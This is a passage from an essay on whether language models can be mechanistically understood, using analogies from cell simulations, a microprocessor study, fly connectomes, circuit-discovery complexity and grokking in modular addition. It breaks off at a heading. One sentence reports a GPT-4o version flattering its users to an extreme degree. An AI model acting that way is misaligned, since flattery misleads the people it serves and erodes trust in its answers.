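A simulation lets people inspect things they cannot easily measure. In Karr and colleagues' simulated cells, the time before DNA copying began varied by 64% and the time spent copying by 39%, yet the whole cycle varied by only 9%. They traced this to the supply of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A cell that starts late has built up a stockpile and copies quickly, while one that starts early soon runs out and must wait for more.

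Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell needs 100 units of nucleotides to copy its DNA and makes 12.5 an hour, and that copying is otherwise very fast. A cell that starts copying after two hours has 25 units and needs six more hours to make the rest. A cell that starts after six hours has 75 units and needs two more hours, so both finish at hour eight.

The researchers had to discover this compact explanation even though they had written every line of the program. *Multi-scale models of whole cells* gives the program's length as nearly 3,000 pages of code. Something similar happened with the minimal cell, where the breakdown of glucose stopped in 33 of 207 simulated cells. The cell makes a molecule called pep from glucose but also uses up pep to bring glucose in, so a cell that runs out of pep cannot make more. Thornburg and colleagues found that putting back one deleted gene, for an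 enzyme that can process glucose without pep, rescued these cells in the simulation, but they had not yet tried it in living cells.

So a whole-cell simulation is partly an explanation and partly a new object of study. Its parts are explanations, since each reaction has a name and a stated role, and a researcher can switch one off to see what follows, but the behavior of the whole still needs explaining. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* describes a contest whose organizers altered the 2012 model and asked contestants to identify the altered version, much as they might study an unfamiliar organism. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026) replaces much of the latest simulation with a short timetable: chromosome copying starts at 5 minutes and ends at 50, the volume has doubled by 65, and the cycle ends at 105.

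A simulation can also reproduce a fact without explaining it. DNA is spread throughout the minimal cell instead of gathering in one region. According to *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution*, two earlier models reproduced this spread only because their builders placed the ribosomes first and then threaded the DNA through the remaining space.

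Anyone who has a language model's weights already has a better simulation than these biologists do, because a copy of the model reproduces its behavior exactly. But the weights are unlabeled numbers, whereas a variable in the cell model stands for something specific, such as the number of Nox proteins. Interpretability researchers therefore have to find the parts of a program that already runs, while the biologists spent years building a running program from parts they could already name.

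### Could a biologist fix a radio?

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought his field needed better language more than it needed more facts. His 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* came out of his work on apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Researchers were publishing thousands of papers a year on it, but how the process worked as a whole seemed to be getting less clear.

Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with their usual methods. They would buy many identical working radios, take them apart, and classify the pieces by color and shape. Then they would remove pieces one at a time. A lucky researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music and discover that it connects the antenna to the rest of the radio. Another laboratory would find a second antenna, used for a different band, and the two groups would argue about which antenna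 was more important until somebody found the switch between the antennas.

These findings would all be true, and they might be enough to fix a radio with a burned-out part. They would not help if a part had gone out of adjustment, because that part would look no different from the others. An engineer could find the fault by measuring signals and comparing them with a circuit diagram, which shows each part's value and connections. A biologist's diagram typically has an arrow from one protein to another labeled "activates", without specifying how strongly or how fast. Lazebnik did not accept the view that cells are too special for the engineer's approach, and compared it to the old belief that only living things could produce organic chemicals.

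Whole-cell models are a fair test of his diagnosis, because a program cannot run on a diagram with vague arrows. Writing everything as code did expose errors, including the one about *lpdA*. But the modelers also lacked facts that no notation could have supplied, such as what 87 unexplained proteins do and how the chromosomes separate. The comparison with a radio also makes the task look easier than it is, because a radio is built from its designers' diagram and no such diagram exists for a cell.

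Describing a language model at the lowest level requires no new notation, because its equations and weights are exact. But researchers lack words like "amplifier" and "tuner" for parts bigger than a single weight and smaller than the whole model. Features and circuits are attempts to supply that vocabulary. Removing one part of a network at a time has the same weakness as doing so with the radio, and a later experiment on a microprocessor examines that weakness.

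### The elegance of biology

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, has written that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics." He meant that gradient descent, like evolution, is a simple process that produces complicated things. The comparison evidently does not discourage Olah, who has spent much of his career looking for circuits in neural networks. But Park quotes the same remark in *The limited upside of interpretability* as a reason for pessimism, because biological systems are hard to predict.

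The comparison with cells supports both of them. Biology has few universal laws, and *Fundamental Cell Behavior Emerges from Whole Cell Simulations of a Minimal Cell* notes that even the minimal cell has no small set of equations like those for a hydrogen atom. But the lac operon works reliably enough for laboratories to use it as a switch. Park himself offers gene editing as a more hopeful precedent. Through much trial and error, scientists have learned to predict some effects of a change from the genetic code alone, though he expects even their most trusted edits to have unforeseen side effects.

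Physicists may find a catalogue of mechanisms unsatisfying. *Interpretability through two lenses* argues that the biological approach adds to the complexity of language models, because it produces millions of features that can combine into an enormous number of circuits. One commenter proposed a different standard, under which a variable is valuable only if people can use it to steer the system predictably and with little effort. The lac repressor easily meets this standard, but a law about the average behavior of all the proteins in a cell might not.

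### Missing parts with no visible effect

Most genes in *E. coli* seem dispensable. When researchers deleted them one at a time, only about 300 of some 4,300 proved essential in a nutrient-rich medium. A cell can survive losing a gene if another gene takes over, as Nox apparently does for *lpdA*, or if it doesn't need the gene under the test conditions. A bacterium without the lac operon grows normally on glucose, so someone who tested it only on glucose would conclude that the operon does nothing.

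The designers of the minimal cell had to allow for such stand-ins. They could not delete every gene that was dispensable on its own, because for some pairs of genes the cell can survive losing either one but not both. Checking for such pairs takes a lot of work, since 4,000 dispensable genes form about eight million pairs.

Language models resemble cells here. They often keep working after engineers remove entire layers, and in 2022 researchers found that when they removed the attention heads GPT-2 was using to supply a name in a sentence, other heads took over much of their function. A circuit for closing brackets would also seem useless if tested only on text without brackets. So a part may matter even when removing it has no effect. Testing combinations of parts is easier in models than in bacteria because engineers can copy a model freely, but even a small model with 576 heads has 165,600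 pairs and nearly 32 million sets of three.

Redundancy is not the main obstacle to understanding cells, though. Researchers have removed most of the minimal cell's redundant parts, but *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides, encodes an assortment* still counts about 15% of the cell's proteins as unexplained. Researchers know that the cell needs nearly all of these proteins, but not why.

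### Exceptions with their own explanations

Mycoplasmas lack the rigid cell wall that nearly all other bacteria have. They also use the three-letter sequence UGA in messenger RNA to encode the amino acid tryptophan, whereas in almost every other organism it makes the ribosome stop.

Penicillin kills many kinds of bacteria by disrupting the construction of their cell walls. A doctor who knew this mechanism could predict that penicillin would fail against mycoplasmas, which have no cell wall, while a doctor who knew only that it kills many bacteria would wrongly expect it to work. Likewise, a biologist who knows how *E. coli* and mycoplasmas each read the codon UGA can predict that *E. coli* will make shortened versions of many mycoplasma proteins. Someone who knows a mechanism can therefore predict where a rule will fail, as long as somebody has checked whether the conditions the mechanism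 depends on hold.

Language models have many exceptions too, as the uneven effects of training on insecure code showed. In biology, exceptions of this kind have made the list of explanations longer without making explanation impossible, and someone usually had to come across an exception before adding it to the list.

This evidence suggests that language models will have many short explanations for particular behaviors, but no short theory of the whole model. A long catalogue of these explanations would help people diagnose and repair known faults. It would be much weaker support for a guarantee about every input, since it might be incomplete.

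A genome also gives biologists a nearly complete list of the proteins a cell can make, so they know that 87 proteins in JCVI-syn3A still need an explanation. Researchers studying language models have no such list. The weights don't mark where one mechanism ends and another begins, so researchers can't tell how many circuits they have missed.

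## A microprocessor and mapped brains: full access without full understanding

People who study cells, forests or the atmosphere can measure only a small part of what goes on in them, but anyone who has a language model's weights can read every number in it, rerun it from exactly the same starting point and change any part of it. Many interpretability researchers think this access makes the comparison with biology too pessimistic.

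### Advantages over neuroscience

In a comment on *The limited upside of interpretability*, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who has also worked in neuroscience, listed the advantages interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. Interpretability researchers know every operation a network performs and how the operations connect. To know as much about the brain, neuroscientists would need its complete wiring diagram and an exact account of how each neuron and synapse (a junction where neurons signal to each other) works. Interpretability researchers also know the learning algorithm and the training data. They can experiment on identical copies of a network, whereas two mice have different brains and life histories. They can read all the weights and activations at once with perfect accuracy, and alter any of them precisely. Erik Jenner added that they can watch a network throughout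 training, and can train small networks on simple tasks to get easier versions to study.

Experiments on models therefore go much faster. Millidge describes neuroscientists training mice for months, inserting probes and then interpreting noisy data from a few animals. An interpretability researcher loads a model, makes an exact change, looks at the results and tries again. Some of these advantages are mainly available to the companies that train the models, since outsiders often lack the training data even when the weights are public.

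Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues more briefly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. But people designed only the architecture and the training procedure, and the unexplained behavior comes from the weights. Potts also admits that access to the networks' internals has so far done little to improve safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its answers, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analyzed the model's circuits to find or fix the problem.

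Park anticipated this reply, writing that easier access does not remove computational irreducibility and would probably speed up interpretability only moderately compared with neuroscience. He is right that access does not shorten an irreducible calculation, but interpretability researchers are looking for a mechanism, and even an irreducible process can have a short one. One way to investigate how much access speeds up that search is to study a system that people can access completely and already understand.

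### A chip studied like a brain

Inspired by Lazebnik's essay about the radio, Jonas and Kording ran such a test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in nearly identical form, the Atari game console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the original Atari games.

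Jonas and Kording treated the microprocessor as a laboratory animal and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they studied only the first ten seconds. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
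|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.) Each transistor does a simple job, such as helping to add two digits, and disabling it makes a game fail if the game needs that job before showing its first picture. None is specific to *Donkey Kong*, though someone who did not know how the chip worked might conclude that some were. The transistors that seemed to do nothing may matter later in the game, or in another program.

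The other methods also found patterns without explaining the chip. An algorithm sorted physically identical transistors into several types by their connections. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew that none of them directly controlled brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms that looked much like brain waves but were only byproducts of the computation.

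Jonas and Kording also tested whether the past activity of one region helped predict the future activity of another. The test correctly suggested that the registers, which store numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. For *Pitfall*, it did not detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording then summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns. Some tracked the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from or writing to memory. These signals are real, but they do not explain how the chip computes.

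Several of these methods look for collective patterns, as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, but they did no better than removing single parts, so the level of description was not the only problem.

### What an engineer knows

An engineer would start with the cycle the processor repeats, in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers and storing the result. To add, it uses a row of one-digit adders. Each takes two binary digits and a carry from the previous place, and produces one digit of the sum and a new carry. So 1 + 1 with no incoming carry gives 0 and a new carry of 1. Each adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

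The engineer can say how each named part's output depends on its inputs. The description of a one-digit adder takes a few lines, but eight of these adders chained together give the right answer for all 131,072 combinations of two eight-digit binary numbers and a starting carry. The description also holds for programs that nobody has written yet, whereas the table of disabled transistors can't be used to reliably predict the effects of disabling them in a fourth game.

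The chip therefore shows that researchers with complete data can still miss a compact explanation. This makes a decade of disappointing interpretability methods weaker evidence that no explanation exists. However, the chip's designers worked from a plan with separate parts, which guaranteed that there was something to find. Nobody planned the weights of a language model, so we cannot infer from the experiment whether they have a similar explanation.

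Even with an account of the chip, the engineer would have to understand the program on the game cartridge to explain *Donkey Kong*. A language model's architecture, which engineers already understand very well, is a bit like the chip, and its weights are more like the program.

Jonas and Kording called their use of the methods naive, and thought neuroscientists could understand a processor with better ones. Disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can do something similar by comparing two prompts that differ by one word. Jonas and Kording also wrote that if they had known the chip had adders, they could have searched for them. The team that photographed the chip used this kind of knowledge when its photographs missed one layer, inferring another 1,018 transistors from the rest of the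 circuit. Interpretability researchers have no comparable list of a language model's standard parts.

### A worm and a fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. Biologists killed single neurons with a laser and used the map to work out which cells make the worm back away from a light touch on its head. But the map was not enough to predict the worm's behavior in general. In a 2023 study, researchers at Princeton stimulated the neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The signals often differed from what the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they are not connected to.

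The fruit fly has more than 500 times as many neurons. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the first map of an adult fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). The main finding, according to Finch (2026) in *Scientists mapped a fruit fly’s 160,000 neurons*, is that the legs do not need a signal from the brain before each step. In September, Google and the Janelia research campus announced a map of a male fly, which Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call the largest brain map so far. It covers 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. Comparing male and female brains, the researchers found 7,205 types that were the same in both sexes and 445 that differed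 or existed in only one. The map does not show what those 445 types do, but it gives researchers a much shorter list to investigate.

Simulations based on the wiring have had some success. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model in which every neuron has identical electrical properties. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses times a single constant, which the modelers found by trial and error. Despite these crude assumptions, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons also activated the motor neurons a fly uses to feed.

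A second model covers 64 types of neuron that the fly uses to see motion. Its builders took the connections from the map but did not know the properties of the neurons and synapses, so they trained the model to detect motion in videos, using the kind of methods that train language models. According to Machine Learning for Science (2024), it had only 735 adjustable parameters. The training used no recordings from flies, but *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024) reports that the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

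The wiring plus 735 numbers is a fairly compact explanation of this part of the fly. It can be short because the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit across the eye, somewhat like a cellular automaton applying one rule to every cell. Other parts of the brain repeat less. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published models have predicted simple functions that biologists already understood from recordings, although one group used a similar approach to find a circuit that seems to control walking.

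A model can succeed at a task without capturing the fly's mechanism. After the male map came out, people posted videos of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault found that most of those with public code did not use the fly's wiring to connect its senses to its movements. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had learned one song and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the fly's play depended mostly on a flexible program trained on top of the connectome.

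### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome usually gives the number of synapses between two neurons, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit. As Mineault explains, the connectome leaves out how strong each synapse is, how much current it passes, how long the signal takes and how each neuron responds. A language model's weights are the exact strengths of its connections. The program that runs the model specifies everything else, including how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs.

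In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex together with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons, a step toward this kind of access. The recordings show what the neurons did while the mouse watched videos. Researchers cannot go back and test the same neurons with a different video, whereas they can rerun a language model with a different input.

Each of the fly's neurons connects to only a small fraction of the others, though, so the wiring alone rules out most explanations. Researchers found that the method used to build the motion model is more likely to work when connections are sparse. In a typical block of a language model, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, so a diagram of which neurons connect would be almost useless. Researchers must work out which connections matter from the weights and activations.

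### The Human Brain Project

Park's main historical example is the Human Brain Project, a European program that began in 2013 to simulate the human brain. He puts its cost at $1.6 billion and says irreducibility doomed it. He says almost a thousand neuroscientists joined a boycott within a year or so, and he quotes one critic, Peter Dayan, who called the goal of a larger brain simulation "radically premature". Park asks why interpreting large networks should succeed where this project failed.

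Irreducibility is a poor explanation for the failure. The way to learn the result of an irreducible process is to simulate it, and the project wanted to build a simulation. The obvious obstacle was missing data. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and almost none of its wiring had been mapped. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, mapping the fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, even with help from AI. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labor.

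Commenters on Park's essay also blamed the project's aims and management. Millidge suggested that it might be an ordinary case of mismanagement, overoptimistic goals and hype, and said that neuroscience as a whole has kept making progress. The history supports this objection. The protest followed a decision by the project's head, Henry Markram, to sideline scientists who study thought and behavior, and in 2015 a mediator criticized the project's governance and exaggerated promises. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million, roughly half the original plan, and had shifted from simulating a whole brain to building brain atlases and shared computing tools.

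The Human Brain Project is still a warning against collecting detail without knowing which questions it should help answer. But it provides little evidence about whether language models have compact explanations, because a language model's developers start with an exact, working simulation of the kind the project never built for the brain.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Complete access to a network does not guarantee that a computer can find what researchers are looking for in a reasonable time. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also form a large part of every transformer. The paper calls a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. A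 local sufficient circuit must match the network's output for one particular input, and a global one for every possible input. The computer's task is to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit with at most *u* neurons.

Trying every set is hopeless. A network with only 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. To show that no clever method is fast in every case, Adolfi and colleagues used a well-known problem called Clique, which asks whether a crowd contains *k* people who all know each other. They turn the crowd into a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances, and two more. The weights are such that the network has a sufficient circuit of

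*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 + 2

neurons exactly when the crowd contains such a group. For a group of five, that is 5 + 10 + 2 = 17 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to solve Clique. But Clique is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, no such method exists.

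Settling for an approximate answer does not necessarily help. Under the same assumption, no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or get as close to the smallest in percentage terms as a researcher likes. But these theorems do not rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size, which would be good enough for many purposes.

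Searching only for very small circuits is also hard. A network with a million neurons has about 10²⁸ sets of five neurons. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, even in shallow networks, search methods must keep slowing down badly as the circuit grows, but their proof relies on a further unproved assumption, FPT ≠ W[1].

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved similar hardness results for many other questions, including finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, and finding a small set that changes the answer when researchers copy in its activations from another input. Global questions can be even harder than local ones. A researcher can check a proposed local circuit by running it on one input, but a global circuit must be right on every input, and nobody knows a fast way to check that.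 This helps explain why a circuit can look correct on a test set and fail elsewhere.

A computer can answer some useful questions quickly. It can find neurons that are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another. It can also find a circuit that is sufficient for one input, along with at least one neuron that is essential to that circuit. One simple way is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and the last neuron is essential to it, but many of the others may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes parts of a network one by one, gives interesting results partly because it solves this easier problem.

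### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems are about the hardest possible networks. The network in the proof has weights chosen to encode a puzzle, and nobody has shown that gradient descent produces anything like it. NP-hard problems can also often be solved in practice. For example, chip makers routinely check their designs with programs called SAT solvers, which solve an NP-hard problem. Adolfi and colleagues proved that computers can efficiently translate the search for local sufficient circuits into a problem for SAT solvers, though this approach may still be too slow for a large language model.

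Redundancy makes experiments that remove one part at a time misleading, but it could also help. If a model has many small circuits that can each do the same job, a search is more likely to find one. Researchers would then have to be careful about calling it the circuit for that behavior.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have such helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Different methods often find different circuits for the same behavior, and many of the circuits fail to reproduce what the model does. We would expect this if the problem were hard in practice, but poor methods or badly chosen questions could have the same effect, as they did with the microprocessor.

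Researchers keep developing faster ways to find circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of network locations it compares, rather than exponentially. This is consistent with the theorems because the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network. A small circuit may still need to be interpreted. Given only the few dozen transistors of an adder, Jonas and Kording would still have had to work out that the circuit adds numbers.

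## Small trained networks: what training builds

Nobody designs the inside of a trained network the way engineers design a microprocessor, so it might contain orderly mechanisms or just a tangle of arithmetic that happens to give the right answers. This is easiest to find out in very small networks, where researchers can look at every part and try every change.

### Wolfram's rule arrays

Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that training builds a tangle. He wanted a system that could learn but was simple enough to draw, so he modified the cellular automaton. In his rule arrays, each cell at each step has its own choice between two rules, such as rules 4 and 146. These choices serve as the system's weights, and learning means finding choices that produce a desired behavior.

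Rule 4 makes a cell 1 only if it was already 1 and both its neighbors were 0, so a lone 1 stays where it is. Under rule 146, a lone 1 turns into two 1s with a gap between them. Mixing the two rules can produce very complicated patterns. Wolfram started from a single 1 and looked for an array of the two rules in which the pattern would survive for exactly 50 steps. His program picked a place in the array at random, switched the rule there, and kept the switch unless it made the result worse. This easily found arrays that worked, and different runs gave different ones. A few were simple, but most produced an intricate pattern that died out after 50 steps for no reason Wolfram could identify.

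A much simpler solution uses rule 4 everywhere, which preserves the lone 1, except in the cell directly below the 1 at the step when it should disappear. That cell uses rule 146, which turns 010 into 0, and the cells on either side stay 0 under rule 4. Wolfram points out that changing this one cell is enough, and that random mutation normally doesn't find this solution.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out computations that happen to do the job, rather than building mechanisms. It draws them from the huge supply of complicated behavior that simple rules can produce, much as someone might make a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He expects these computations to be irreducible, so people could trace every step and still have no general account of why the system works. He allows for "pockets" of reducibility, where short accounts are possible, but doubts they will always concern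 anything people care about.

His pictures show that the arrays look complicated, which is weak evidence that they are irreducible. The formal definition of irreducibility doesn't apply to a pattern that only has to last 50 steps. Some of the complexity comes from the search, which keeps switches that make no difference to the result, and nothing removes them later. In one run on a similar task, the program kept 780 of the 1,705 switches it tried, and over long stretches the kept switches did not change the pattern's lifetime. If the search had also penalized each use of rule 146, it would at least have ranked the one-cell solution above the others.

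Wolfram qualified the picture in the Wolfram Institute's *What's Special about Life?* in November 2025. He used random mutation to find ordinary four-color cellular automata that produce three equal blocks of color after 50 steps. In the example he follows most closely, complicated behavior was common early in the search and had almost disappeared by the time the rule met the goal. He then searched for rules that produce equal numbers of cells in each color. Most of the solutions were fragile, and changing one cell typically ruined the result. When he kept only mutations that also held up under such changes, the exact solutions were usually simple. So how orderly the result is depends on the goal of the search, and requiring robustness seems to favor order.

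Another of Wolfram's results is harder for optimists to dismiss, because it suggests that people may not be able to understand the shortest description of a computation. Wolfram used a formula to build an array that computes the function behind rule 30, and its workings are fairly easy to follow. But it is considerably larger than the smallest array for the same function, and also larger than the arrays that mutation finds. Those smaller arrays have no obvious structure.

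### Slopes instead of mutations

Gradient descent differs from Wolfram's search in ways that could matter. Testing a mutation shows only whether that one change helped, while each step of gradient descent uses the slope of the error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation computes these slopes efficiently by applying the chain rule and reusing intermediate results. In a network with a million weights, estimating the slopes by nudging each weight separately would take a million forward passes, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as a few. Biological evolution is closer to Wolfram's search, because an organism can't calculate which mutation would help its offspring.

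Wolfram tried something in between by testing every possible switch and then making the best one. On a lifetime task, starting from an array with the same rule everywhere, this led slowly to a solution he calls very "mechanical". When the task was to compute a step-shaped function, the method got stuck from almost any starting point, although random mutation had succeeded. Following a slope has an advantage over choosing the best switch. As Wolfram explains, the effects of very small changes to weights simply add up, so a program can adjust all of them together, but two switches in a rule array can have a joint effect that neither has alone. A large network also has so many weights that when changing one doesn't help, changing another often will.

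He also trained ordinary networks with about 100 weights by gradient descent, and still could not see how they worked. But he judged this mainly from plots of the values inside them, and a different kind of plot can reveal order that the first one doesn't show.

Another difference is regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training. In the common form called weight decay, each step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction. If the fraction is 0.1%, a weight that does nothing to lower the loss shrinks by half in about 700 steps. Wolfram's search has no similar way to remove leftover parts that don't help.

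### Addition around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it must return their sum, minus 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, but there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it saw 30% of them in training. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

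The network works by placing numbers around a circle. Let *k* be a whole number from 1 to 112, called the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The first weights turn *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point that lies *ka*/113 of a turn around the circle, and do the same for *b*. Adding numbers then becomes adding turns. Going past a full turn changes nothing, which is just what addition modulo 113 requires. The middle of the network combines the coordinates to get

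cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

The output weights then give each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1, its maximum. Because 113 is prime, a wrong *c* never gives a whole number of turns, so the cosine is less than 1.

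One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The five waves peak together only at the right answer, and elsewhere they partly cancel. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

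As a smaller example, suppose we add 5 and 4 modulo 7, so the right answer is 2, and use only the frequencies 1 and 2.

| Possible answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score from *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

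The first frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by only 0.38. With both, it leads by 1.60.

### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores for all 113 possible answers to every question. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 each closely followed a formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activity with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change.

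Interventions on the scores gave even stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, but removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. So the part of the scores that the explanation leaves out was slightly harmful noise. The explanation is compact and covers the whole network's behavior, and anyone can check it on every possible input.

The explanation also shows what happened during training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized answers. It then gradually developed the circular method, while its performance on unseen questions stayed poor. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and the network succeeded on new questions only at this stage. Without weight decay or some other regularization, the networks never made this transition. The apparently sudden improvement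 was the end of a gradual change, though Nanda and colleagues could not predict when it would come.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training determines each neuron's frequency. They studied a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate. A single neuron still gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels when the network adds the outputs of many neurons with the same frequency. A neuron's final frequency depends on its random starting weights, but the general form of the solution stays the same from run to run.

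This network is about as unlike Wolfram's wall of found stones as a trained network could be, but it is a favorable case. The task has a short, exact rule that the researchers knew in advance, and working out the network's method still took a lot of manual effort. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the use of Fourier transforms, which split a pattern into waves, is specific to modular addition.

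### Clocks and pizzas

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks use a different method for the same task. They called the new method the "pizza" and the one that Nanda and colleagues had described the "clock". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the average depends on the sum of the two numbers. On a clock face, for example, the average of the points for 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the average of the points for 1 and 5. But the average for 1 and 5 is closer to the center and gives a weaker signal, and the average for 12 and 6 is the center itself, which has no direction. For such pairs, the network has to rely on other frequencies. Zhong and colleagues also found both methods in a single network.

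This was a problem for interpretability because if small networks learn unrelated methods for one simple task, explaining one network may help little in explaining another, and a large model might contain many methods for the same task.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the methods are essentially the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares them to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to an evenly spaced set, and only one number is in both sets. Similarly, a neuron with a given frequency is active for a set of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies together single out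 one answer. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the neurons' sets can only be approximate.

The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and experiments with a wide range of moduli support this. McCracken and colleagues also found that a network with one hidden layer learns every possible frequency if it receives the numbers in a fixed code, but only a handful if it can learn its own code. They say they don't know why this happens or how many neurons each frequency requires.

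Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared hundreds of trained networks and found that the supposed clock and pizza networks arrange the numbers in almost exactly the same way. A clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published also contained the pizza's averages. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

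The account of the output as a sum of cosines that peaks at the right answer has held up, but the account of how the first neurons produce it has changed. Biologists studying the lac operon similarly had the right table but a partly wrong mechanism. Correcting the account of the network was much easier because anyone could download the old network and examine it again.

### Finding the second-largest number

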